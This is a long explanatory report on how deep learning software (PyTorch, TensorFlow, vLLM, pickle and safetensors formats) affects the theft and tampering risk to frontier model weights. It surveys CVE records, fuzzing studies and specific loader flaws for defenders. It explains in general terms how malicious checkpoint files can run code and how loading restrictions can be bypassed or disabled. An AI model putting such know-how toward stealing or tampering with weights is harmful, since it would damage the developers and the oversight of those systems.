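# The security record of deep learning software and the protection of frontier model weights

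## The software behind a frontier model and what attackers want from it

Developers use deep learning software to train neural networks, save them to disk and run them for users. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model or modify it. In a study of how AI companies could protect weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could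 not be recovered (Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024).

Maintainers and outside researchers have published a long record of flaws in the programs that handle model weights. Few outsiders ever see how a leading AI company has set up its own systems, so much of what the public can learn about the security of frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable current models, comes from the record of software that these models share with others.

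### The layers of the stack

Almost no developer writes all of this software alone. A typical system has about eight layers of software, running on or around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic.

| Layer | What it does | Examples | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU software | Runs calculations on the chips and moves data between them | NVIDIA driver, CUDA, NCCL | NVIDIA |
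| Framework | Library in which developers define and train models | PyTorch; JAX | PyTorch Foundation; Google |
| Distributed training | Splits one model over many GPUs | DeepSpeed; Megatron | PyTorch Foundation; NVIDIA |
| Cluster scheduling | Decides which machines run which job | Slurm; Kubernetes; Ray | NVIDIA; Cloud Native Computing Foundation; PyTorch Foundation |
| Serialization format | Rules for writing a model to a file and reading it back | safetensors; pickle | PyTorch Foundation; the Python project |
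| Serving stack | Loads the model, takes requests, returns answers | vLLM | PyTorch Foundation |
| Container | Bundles a program with everything it needs to run | Docker images | Docker, and whoever publishes the image |
| Packages | Smaller libraries that the other layers import | Thousands on Python's public index | Companies and many individual volunteers |

The PyTorch Foundation appears in five of the eight rows. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) lists its projects as PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray, safetensors and Helion, a tool for writing GPU programs. Several began outside the foundation. The University of California, Berkeley contributed vLLM, according to the PyTorch Foundation, and Ray joined in October 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). Safetensors came from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public site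 for sharing models, according to It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors*. Hosted projects adopt the foundation's open governance and receive operational support, while the wider "ecosystem" projects around PyTorch govern themselves.

The code changes quickly. PyTorch shipped three releases in the third quarter of 2026, Simpson reports, and vLLM ships one every two weeks. vLLM recently removed an old execution engine, along with 37,000 lines of code. Anyone who keeps a private, modified copy of such a project (a fork) has to merge in each security fix or go without it.

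### From the training cluster to the user

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, often with the state needed to resume training. Before the first save, the weights exist only as slices in the memory of a training cluster, because a frontier model is too large for one GPU. Slurm schedules the work on many such clusters. NVIDIA bought the company that maintains Slurm and has promised to keep it open source. NVIDIA says that more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers use Slurm, as do developers of large AI models.

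The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the software on one cluster. Arcee trained its largest model on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs managed by another company, Prime Intellect. It used a modified version of the training framework TorchTitan on top of nightly builds of PyTorch, which are daily snapshots of the project's code taken before a release. Early nightlies did not fully support the new chips and later ones ran slower, so the team searched for a version that worked. It then switched to a newer nightly in the middle of the run and gained about 5% in speed. The team made each of these choices for performance, but they mean that the program holding the weights may not match any release number a defender finds in a security advisory.

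Saving a checkpoint is slow at this scale, and developers have built ways around the delay. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compares several, including one that caches the model's state in the host machine's ordinary memory and writes it to disk only after many training steps. With Megatron's default method, a separate script has to rearrange the checkpoint whenever the developer changes how the model is split across GPUs. Each of these shortcuts and conversions passes the weights through another program and may leave an extra copy behind. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding an additional, less secure copy.

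An attacker may find many copies of a model's weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a fully open project, releases intermediate checkpoints from every training stage of its six models, as well as the final weights and compressed versions. A closed developer presumably keeps a similar collection on internal storage, where the last checkpoints are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. The file format also affects security, because loading a file in pickle, Python's built-in format, can run code contained in the file. The safetensors format exists to avoid that.

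Testing and fine-tuning then load the weights repeatedly. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then had a single model learn from all of them. It kept the specialists' weights in central storage, and the training program fetched them on demand. DeepSeek's platform for sandboxes, restricted environments where models practise tasks by executing commands, manages hundreds of thousands of them in one cluster and coordinates them with the GPU training schedule. This kind of training run constantly executes code that a model has just written, so the safety of the weights depends partly on the strength of the sandboxes.

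Last, the developer copies the checkpoint to the servers that answer users. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a deployment guide for an open model of 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much software this takes. The operator starts a container image with vLLM built for CUDA 13, on a host with a recent enough NVIDIA driver. NCCL carries data between the GPUs, a loader reads the safetensors files, and a separate store can hold intermediate results for reuse. In one layout, a router sends each request first to a worker that reads the prompt and then to another that writes the answer. Every worker's container needs the whole checkpoint, so each worker the operator adds as traffic grows is another place from which a program can read the weights. Some of the images in the guide are nightly builds, as at Arcee. The guide's launch commands also turn on an option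 to trust code that comes with the model, although the safetensors files themselves contain no code.

### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Encryption can protect a checkpoint on disk and on the network, but programs normally have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. In an ordinary system, the weights are therefore unencrypted in GPU memory throughout training, in host memory while a checkpoint is waiting to be written to disk, in the memory of any program that converts or tests the model, and on every server that runs the model for users.

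Confidential computing narrows this gap by using hardware to keep memory encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while a program works on it. RAND asks for it only from the fourth of its five security levels, and then only "when available". It shuts out the machine's operator and other programs on the same host, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the serving program, which runs inside the protected area and needs the unencrypted weights.

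A remote code execution flaw lets an outsider run their own program on the victim's machine. This is the kind of flaw to fear most in a serving stack because it can put the intruder's code in the same process as the decrypted weights, with that process's permissions.

### Theft and tampering

An intruder who gets that far can steal the weights by moving them out of the system meant to hold them (exfiltration), or change weights, code or data (tampering). RAND's study covers only theft, so a company could follow all of its advice and still not know whether it is protected against tampering.

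Theft has to contend with size. The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up:

1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

The number of bytes used to store each parameter changes over a model's life. During training, DeepSeek keeps a 4-byte master copy of each weight, which comes to 6.4 terabytes for its 1.6-trillion-parameter model before any other training state. For serving, it stores the model's expert layers, which hold most of the weights, at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. Kimi K3 would take 5.6 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, but the files Moonshot released take 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to serve also makes it quicker to steal, and the smallest copies are on the public-facing servers.

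If somebody limits or watches outgoing traffic, the size of frontier models makes theft easier to notice or prevent, as RAND expected. Otherwise, size delays a thief only briefly, because 2 terabytes can pass through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Because the thief takes a copy, nothing appears to be missing.

Tampering requires no such transfer. A small change to a file or a line of code may be enough, though the intruder needs write access rather than the read access needed for theft. An alteration made during training passes into every later checkpoint and every server, so a saboteur has more reason to reach the training cluster than a thief, who gains little there if a server holds the same model. Tampering can also go unnoticed because corrupted software does not always crash or report an error. The Kimi K3 guide warns of two settings on AMD chips which, if they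 disagree, "corrupt output without an error". That is an ordinary configuration mistake, and an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would presumably take more care. The defence against tampering is to compare the files with a trustworthy reference copy or fingerprint, which does not prevent theft.

### How a flaw becomes public

Most published flaws are first reported privately. A researcher, a user or, increasingly, an AI system finds the problem and tells the maintainers. The finder then keeps quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the maintainers prepare a fix. The two sides set a date and publish an advisory that lists what the flaw affects, what it lets an attacker do and which version fixes it. This process is only a custom, and some finders publish at once. A flaw that somebody finds or uses before the maker has a fix is called a zero-day, and updating offers no protection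 against it until the fix exists.

During this process, the flaw receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of those letters, a year and a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Stealing weights harms their confidentiality, and tampering with them harms their integrity. The program authorises several kinds of organisation to assign CVEs, often including the product's maker, which usually has the first opportunity. The assigning organisation must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of disclosing the flaw. The record must name at least one affected product and should list the repaired versions, but a flaw can have a CVE without a fix.

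The CVSS score, which is separate from the CVE identifier, rates a flaw's general severity from 0 to 10, regardless of where the software is deployed. To a developer, a flaw rated 9.8 may matter less on an isolated test machine than one rated 6 on a server that holds weights. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the known exploited list, which records vulnerabilities that attackers have used and includes only those that already have a CVE.

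Some of the program's rules complicate CVE counts. Flawed library code gets one CVE even if a hundred products contain it, but if a hundred products each misuse a function that can be used safely, each known case gets its own. Assigning organisations may also decide that a well-documented and widely known default setting is not a vulnerability, however dangerous it is in practice, and they can choose whether to count a deliberately backdoored product as one.

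### Why frontier developers are largely missing from the record

The same rules advise against assigning CVEs for products "that are not and were never publicly available", such as a laboratory's internal training code. MITRE, which assigns identifiers when no other organisation does, publishes no records for undisclosed vulnerabilities. Online services can receive CVEs, since the rules forbid refusing one merely because it involves cloud or AI technology. But the rules encourage disclosure chiefly where a flaw could cause significant harm or where outsiders need to act. When a company fixes its own servers, its customers usually have nothing to install.

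Much frontier software falls into this gap. According to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, Anthropic runs a custom inference engine and its own low-level chip programs on Amazon's Trainium processors. The article also mentions a private fork of vLLM among the other software on those chips. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes a 2025 company postmortem that says Claude runs on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs; the company added that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail". Lockwood, who collects such disclosures, reports that Anthropic also uses Kubernetes and, apparently, JAX. DeepSeek wrote its own inference engine, file system and sandbox platform. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights but only parts of the company's infrastructure.

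The public record is therefore only indirect evidence about these companies, and it can mislead in either direction. A laboratory may have removed the feature that contained a published flaw, or may run it where outsiders cannot reach it. Code that a company wrote from scratch has no CVEs largely because outside researchers cannot examine it, so the lack of CVEs does not show that the code is secure. The public record is most informative about forks. A private fork of vLLM starts with every flaw that vLLM had on the day of the copy, including undiscovered ones. When the public project later publishes a fix, attackers can learn from the advisory where to look, and the fork stays exposed until its owner merges the change.

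## What vulnerability counts say about deep learning frameworks

In May 2026 one public listing, *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, showed 403 CVEs for TensorFlow, Google's older framework, and 7 for PyTorch. The gap mostly reflects how hard people searched each framework for flaws, and how many of the flaws they found received a CVE, rather than how safe each one is. Since 2024 PyTorch has received more CVEs than TensorFlow.

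### Recounting the CVEs

Five of the seven PyTorch entries concern TorchServe, a separate program for serving models, and the other two concern the framework itself. The TensorFlow entries include some for Keras, a companion library for defining models. Listings group records by maker and product name, and these names are inconsistent, so the count is worth repeating with other databases.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds scores and product names to CVE records, and the site stack.watch counts NVD entries by year. OSV, a database of flaws in open source software, sorts them by package. depscope.dev lists 43 OSV entries for PyTorch's Python package, which cover 31 distinct flaws.

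| Year | TensorFlow (NVD) | PyTorch (NVD) | PyTorch (OSV, by year in the CVE number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 164 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 2026 (part) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 432 | 22 | 31 |

Even these figures are incomplete. The TensorFlow column lists no CVEs for 2026, but the listing with 403 entries includes one from February. The two CVEs for 2025 do not include CVE-2025-55559, which lets an attacker crash TensorFlow through a common image-processing operation. Another tally, *PyTorch torch Vulnerabilities*, lists 12 CVEs for PyTorch, so the PyTorch count is 7, 12, 22 or 31 depending on the source.

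About 84% of TensorFlow's CVEs date from 2021 and 2022, so the total is a poor guide to the code people run today. The number of new CVEs fell from 201 in 2021 to 164 in 2022. *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "exponential growth" in TensorFlow's vulnerabilities, but its figures, 243 for 2021 and 407 by January 2023, appear to be running totals.

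RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* lists 432 CVEs for TensorFlow, of which 260 have public exploit code and none is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. The amount of exploit code is probably less alarming than it sounds, because TensorFlow asks everyone who reports a flaw for a minimal example, and for most of these flaws the example just crashes the program.

### How hard people looked

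Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. TensorFlow's maintainers adopted it early, and the project's code repository has a fuzzing directory beside its security advisories. The 2021 advisories credit the project's own staff and a researcher at Baidu Security, among others.

Academic groups then automated the search. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested both frameworks' compiled C++ code, where every argument has a declared type. The tool varies inputs of the correct types until something fails, then writes a short Python program that causes the same failure through the framework's higher-level functions. Developers fixed 61 previously unknown flaws as a result, and 39 CVEs were assigned. NVD has only one CVE for PyTorch up to the end of 2023, so nearly all of the 39 must belong to TensorFlow.

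Other bug finders received far fewer CVEs. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, ran equivalent functions from six frameworks on the same inputs and looked for crashes and differing results. They found 257 bugs, all of which the developers acknowledged, and received 8 CVEs. Even excluding the 80 bugs that caused no crash, that is less than one CVE for every twenty bugs, compared with almost two for every three for IvySyn. A framework's CVE total therefore depends heavily on which finders asked for CVEs and which maintainers agreed.

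The most useful comparison tests both frameworks the same way. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) used FlashFuzz, a tool that favours inputs that reach new parts of the code, to fuzz each tested function in the latest versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow for eight hours. FlashFuzz found 20 new bugs in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. In the same year, NVD recorded 16 CVEs for PyTorch and 2 for TensorFlow. The fuzzing results do not support a ratio of fifty to one in either direction, although the experiment did not weigh how dangerous the bugs were, and the tool may suit one framework better than the other.

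Part of the 2025 rise in PyTorch's CVE count also came from fuzzing. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, a fuzzer that uses language models to write test programs, guided by the results of earlier tests. One of the PyTorch bugs it found, now CVE-2025-46148, makes the framework return wrong results without crashing. At least four of PyTorch's CVEs from that year concern only wrong or inconsistent results. These bugs could spoil a training run, but it is hard to see how a thief would use them to steal the weights.

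Fuzzers have also begun to test GPU code. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 new memory errors in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (Baidu's framework), most of which caused no crash. The team reported them on the projects' public issue pages, and CVE counts omit any flaw recorded only there.

Vulnerability counts can also miss flaws found in paid audits. Trail of Bits' *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026) covers the version of PyTorch that runs models on phones and other small devices. It reports at least 27 numbered findings, including several errors in checking the size of a tensor, the multi-dimensional array of numbers these programs work on. None of the four CVEs that stack.watch lists for PyTorch's products in 2026 is for ExecuTorch.

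### What each project agrees to call a vulnerability

TensorFlow and PyTorch take almost the same position on models from strangers. TensorFlow's policy states that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code" (a graph is the model's calculation written out as a program). PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, states that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code". Both recommend running such models in a sandbox. The reasoning is that anyone who can supply the model can already control the program that runs it, so a memory error in the framework gives them little extra.

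The TensorFlow project treats memory corruption in an operator, a function that performs one calculation on tensors, as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". Anyone who reports such a flaw should demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The project also does not consider it a vulnerability if one customer's model crashes a server that several customers share.

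The policy also lists the input formats that TensorFlow's developers consider safe to accept from untrusted sources, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV but not JPEG. Under the policy's wording, a flaw in reading GIF files would count as a vulnerability, but the same flaw in reading JPEG files would not. CVE counts don't show this difference, which matters to operators who let users upload photographs.

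Most of the operator flaws that TensorFlow published in 2021 and 2022 would presumably not count as vulnerabilities under these tests today. FlashFuzz still found 22 new bugs in 2025, so the narrower definition explains the drop to one or two CVEs a year better than safer code does. Researchers may also have stopped requesting CVEs that they expected the project to refuse.

PyTorch also changed its policy, but its vulnerability count rose. The policy in version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and did not mention untrusted models. The policy in version 2.6.0 is far longer, and its advice on safe use begins with a warning that the project considers none of the topics covered there to be vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Outsiders can still obtain a CVE from another organisation, and some of the resulting records show disagreement over whether a vulnerability exists. One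 record, for a pooling function, describes the flaw's existence as "still doubted" and links to PyTorch's policy. Another concerns PyTorch's tools for running code on other machines, and several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended. GitLab's *PyTorch* page includes a similar advisory that its publisher withdrew because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

That known functionality deserves more attention from anyone protecting weights than most of the CVEs do. PyTorch's distributed features pass messages between machines so that many of them can train one model. For speed, these features do not check who sent a message, do not encrypt anything and run whatever work arrives. PyTorch's policy warns that anybody with access to the network can run code with the permissions of the user who started the program, and on a training cluster that program holds the weights.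 TensorFlow's server for distributed computing works the same way, and its policy contains the same warning. Both projects document this behavior as a design choice, so neither count includes it and no update will remove it. The protection has to come from controlling who can reach the network.

### Counting repairs instead of CVEs

Researchers can avoid some of these labelling problems by going through a project's code changes and counting those that repair a security flaw. For *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched the full history of seven libraries up to September 2021. They found 5,609 candidate changes by keyword and identified 683 flaws by reading them, including 250 in TensorFlow and 75 in PyTorch. They found only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow.

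Lai and colleagues used a similar method on five projects up to January 2023 and counted 3,049 flaws, including 2,154 in TensorFlow and 217 in PyTorch. TensorFlow had nearly twice as much C and C++ code as PyTorch, but that cannot explain a tenfold gap. Part of the gap may come from the search keywords, which the team tuned on TensorFlow's security advisories because no other project in the study kept official ones. The keywords therefore probably matched the wording of TensorFlow's fixes better than that of the other projects.

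Both studies also use "vulnerability" loosely. In the first, the most common kind is the memory leak, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Few of these leaks would help an attacker, and 64 of them are in NumPy, a general library for numerical work. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) looked only for published flaws in PyTorch and Keras that could let a malicious model run code or do something close to it. It found far fewer, with one in PyTorch and seven in Keras, all seven in model loading.

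TensorFlow may well have had more flaws than PyTorch in 2021, when it had the larger codebase. But estimates of the ratio range from nearly 1:1 to 10:1, depending on the method, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from them about the current versions.

A buyer cannot settle the matter by scanning the code either. Static analysers look for errors in source code without running it. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues ran five popular analysers on code with 410 known flaws from TensorFlow, PyTorch and two other libraries. They counted a flaw as found if a tool's warning matched the flaw that developers later repaired. Together, the five tools found 5 of the 410, or about 1.2%. The paper cites an earlier study of ordinary software in which such tools found between 20% and 53% of flaws.

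The tools did badly because several of them rely on lists of risky C functions, which omit the project-specific commands TensorFlow uses for its checks. The tools also could not trace a value from the Python function where a user enters it to the C++ code that mishandles it. These are older tools, and researchers have since applied language models to the problem, as in *Rise From The Ashes* (2026). A clean report from a conventional scanner is still very weak evidence that a framework is safe.

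### How a missing check corrupts memory

The typical TensorFlow CVE involves an operator that fails to check the shape or size of its inputs. A developer calls the operator from Python, which passes the tensors to compiled C++ or GPU code. That code calculates how much memory it needs and loops through the tensor's values. For speed, C++ does not automatically check that each access stays within the memory allocated for the tensor, so the programmer has to write the check.

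An operator that takes a tensor of data and a tensor of positions can run past the end of the shorter one if it doesn't check that their shapes match. TensorFlow's DynamicStitch had this flaw (CVE-2023-25659) until versions 2.11.1 and 2.12.0. An operator that reads past the end may crash or return data stored next to the tensor in memory. Writing past the end is worse, because it overwrites other data and in some cases lets an attacker run code.

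Sizes can go wrong even when the shapes match. An ordinary signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. CVE-2023-25667 concerned the memory that TensorFlow needs for a series of images. A Full HD frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, so 346 frames need

346 × 1,920 × 1,080 × 3 = 2,152,396,800 values

which is slightly too many. The result wraps round to a negative number, and any later step that relies on it works with a false size. With 345 frames the sum still fits, which is why ordinary testing can miss such a flaw for years. Of the 250 TensorFlow flaws that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues collected, 63 were integer overflows like this one.

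Mismatched tensor shapes are another common cause. In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues studied the causes of 376 past flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The 278 TensorFlow flaws came from its advisories. PyTorch had only four CVEs at the time, so the team searched its public issue pages and narrowed 1,739 keyword matches to 98 flaws. Mismatched shapes caused 70 of the TensorFlow flaws and 15 of the PyTorch ones. To find similar mistakes elsewhere in the frameworks, the researchers turned these causes into rules for a fuzzer, Orion, which reported 135 flaws in newer versions. Developers confirmed 76 of these, and 69 were previously unknown.

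Sometimes the check exists but does not run. TensorFlow's default mode executes each operation immediately and skips the functions that work out tensor shapes in advance, including any checks inside them. TensorFlow's developers consider the risk low, again because an attacker would need to control the model, but they advise against serving models in this mode.

With many of the published flaws, an operator detects the bad input and stops the whole program, which interrupts the service but exposes no weights. An attacker usually cannot call an operator directly and, as Deng and colleagues point out, has to craft a model that contains it. A company that runs only its own models therefore blocks the usual route to these flaws. The remaining danger is an operator whose tensor sizes depend on what a user sends, such as a long video.

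### Four flaws sorted by who controls the input

Consider a company that trains its own model on a closed network and lets the public upload images to it. Four published PyTorch flaws would look like this, with the most urgent to patch at the top:

| Flaw | Who must control the input | What it allows | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF reader in torchvision, PyTorch's image library (CVE-2026-65918) | Any user who can upload an image | Crash, or disclosure of nearby memory | 7.1 |
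| Restricted checkpoint loader (CVE-2026-24747) | Whoever supplies the checkpoint | Memory corruption, possibly running code | 8.8 |
| RemoteModule, part of the distributed features (CVE-2024-48063, disputed) | Someone already on the cluster's network | Running code on another machine | 9.8 |
| Buffer overflow when compiling certain models (PYSEC-2025-208) | Whoever writes the model | Crash | 7.5 |

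INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65918* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the GIF flaw the lowest CVSS score of the four, but it is the only one that a stranger can trigger. It discloses only memory next to the image data, which could include another user's request or a password but not terabytes of weights. If the company does not use torchvision to read GIF files, it can ignore the flaw.

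OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes the checkpoint flaw, which affects a loading mode that PyTorch had recommended as safe. It is potentially the most serious of the four for weight theft, because an attacker could run code inside the program that loads the model. But the attacker first has to get someone to load a malicious file. A company that loads only its own checkpoints therefore has time to patch, while one whose researchers try out models from the internet should patch this flaw first.

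The RemoteModule vulnerability has the highest score, 9.8, in the list kept by the security company Corgea. But an attacker who can reach RemoteModule can usually reach the rest of PyTorch's distributed features, which are designed to run incoming work, so the patch in version 2.5.0 does little to stop such an attacker. If outsiders or ordinary office computers can reach the cluster's network, the company should block that access at once, whichever version of PyTorch it runs.

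The last flaw matters least to this company, whose own staff write the model. It would matter more to a cloud provider whose customers bring their own models, though even there it allows only a crash. Its score also shows how arbitrary ratings for operator flaws can be. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-208* (2025) has a score of 7.5 because the scorer assumed an attack over the network without an account. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-195* (2025) describes memory corruption in another PyTorch function, torch.lstm_cell, and has a score of 4.8 because the scorer assumed an attacker with an account on the machine. Exploiting either flaw requires getting PyTorch to run particular operations. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, but much of the gap comes from the scorers' different assumptions about the attacker.

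Once a company has decided which flaws matter, it needs to know whether its version contains the fixes, and the databases differ on this too. Of the entries on depscope.dev that come from the Python community's advisory database, 11 list no fixed version. For four of those flaws, including the one in torch.lstm_cell, GitHub's entry on the same page lists one. A scanner that relies on the Python database will keep reporting those four after the company has updated. Anyone with a private fork has to check the code itself for the fix.

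## Choosing a safe file format for model weights

Safetensors is the safest common format for storing weights alone, because its files contain only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Most of the alternatives can also store the model's structure, and some can store program code. This lets one file hold everything a user needs to run the model, but it also lets an attacker who writes or alters the file do more damage.

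### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) calls this list a "pickle program". Python's loader carries out the instructions in order. Most put a number or text into temporary storage, or gather such values into a list. But one kind of instruction names a function for Python to import, and another calls that function with the stored values.

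A pickle file of model weights contains instructions to call functions because a tensor is not one of Python's basic types. To save a tensor, PyTorch records the name of a function that rebuilds it and the values to pass to that function. The format does not limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can write a file that makes the loader run system commands before the user has received anything to inspect. Pickle is designed to work this way, so no update will remove the danger, and Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

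PyTorch's standard save function writes a ZIP archive in which one file holds the pickle instructions and a folder holds the numbers as plain data, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. PyTorch can also read pickle instructions from a TAR archive, as *DITTO* (2026) points out. Anyone checking a model therefore has to know which parts the loader will open, and can't rely on the file's name.

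Despite the warnings, pickle use has grown. *PickleFuzzer* cites a measurement in which monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

A company that loads only its own checkpoints is still at risk if an intruder can write to its storage. The intruder can put code into a checkpoint, and the next training machine to load it runs that code with access to the weights. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cites a case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where an intern attacked training on a large cluster partly by inserting such code into checkpoints.

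### How the formats compare

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save models. It examines whether each file holds the whole model or only its weights, and whether it stores code or data. The table gives the paper's results for the main deep learning formats. It also includes GGUF and safetensors, which the paper left for future research.

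| Format | What the file stores | Can it run code by design? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | Almost any Python object, including a whole model | Yes, on loading |
| PyTorch, weights_only loading | Weights and simple values | No |
| Keras, safe_mode off | Whole model, possibly with Python code | Yes, on loading |
| Keras, safe_mode on | Whole model | No |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Whole model, as a graph and weights | Yes, when the model runs |
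| ONNX | Whole model, as a graph of standard operators and weights | No |
| GGUF | Weights and metadata | No |
| safetensors | Weights and metadata | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the format isn't intended to run code, but researchers have found ways to run code through two of these formats anyway. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the danger depends mostly on how much the loader can build from a file. A weights-only format is safer because the loader builds little, but the user then has to get the code for the model's structure elsewhere, and that code may be malicious too.

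### PyTorch's weights_only loading

When the weights_only option is on, PyTorch still reads pickle files, but with its own restricted loader. This loader imports nothing while reading a file and calls only functions on an allowlist, mainly those that rebuild tensors. PyTorch made the option the default in version 2.6, after warning users of the change since version 2.4.

In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run commands even with weights_only on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix. In OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the finder wrote that PyTorch's official documentation described the option as safe and that people used it for that reason. Version 2.6.0 repaired the option and made it the default, so the flaw mainly affected careful users of older versions who had turned the option on themselves. Other users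 of those versions were already loading pickle files without restrictions.

The maintainers of vLLM, a program for serving models, had responded to an earlier report about malicious models by turning on PyTorch's `weights_only` setting. According to Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass*, this did not solve the problem on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0, so an operator who installed the repaired vLLM could still be exposed through an old copy of PyTorch.

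The memory-corruption flaw of January 2026, CVE-2026-24747, came from two missing checks, according to OSV. The loader let a file use an instruction meant for dictionaries (Python's tables of names and values) on other kinds of object. It also didn't check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data in the archive, an error similar to the size errors behind many TensorFlow flaws. Comments in Android's copy of PyTorch's loader list limits on which types a file may construct and which it may append to, but none for the dictionary instruction. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both problems. CISA knew of no exploitation on January 30, according to its note in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), but that was three days after publication, too early to be very reassuring.

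Finding out whether a system has the fix is harder than it should be. GitHub's entry for the flaw lists two very old versions of a package called "pytorch", but the package people install is called "torch", so a scanner that reads only this entry may miss the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) uses the correct name and lists every affected version up to 2.9.1. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* marks the PyTorch packages in two Debian Linux releases as vulnerable. One of these packages is version 2.6.0, which has the 2025 fix but not the 2026 one.

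PyTorch's current documentation warns that weights_only does not prevent a file from crashing the program and that memory corruption "might still be possible". It adds that a file can load without trouble and still produce an object that corrupts memory when other code uses it. The same passage in the PyTorch 2.6 documentation had none of these warnings.

The option is also easy to turn off. If a checkpoint contains a type that is not on the allowlist, loading fails with an error message listing two remedies for people who trust the source: turn weights_only off, or add the type to the allowlist. According to the message, turning it off "will likely succeed", which is tempting to an engineer with a stalled training run. An administrator can prevent this by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1, which imposes the restriction on every call to PyTorch's load function,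 even if the calling code turns it off.

Large training programs often need to load more than plain tensors. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes how Megatron adds its own classes to PyTorch's allowlist and uses a separate restricted loader for the extra state that 8-bit training requires. Each addition gives an attacker one more piece of code to call from a malicious file. A reviewer should therefore ask any company that says it uses weights_only to show its allowlist.

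### Keras safe_mode

A .keras file is a ZIP archive that includes a JSON configuration file describing the model's layers. Keras supports Lambda layers, which can contain any Python code. The safe_mode option, added in version 2.13 and on by default, stops Keras from loading that code.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a malicious file run code when loaded. Three were in Keras and three were in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models. Keras's safe_mode had no earlier CVEs, but the researchers found that Keras's developers had fixed a weakness in it in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. Somebody had reported the weakness almost a year earlier to a bug bounty site, which apparently rejected the report.

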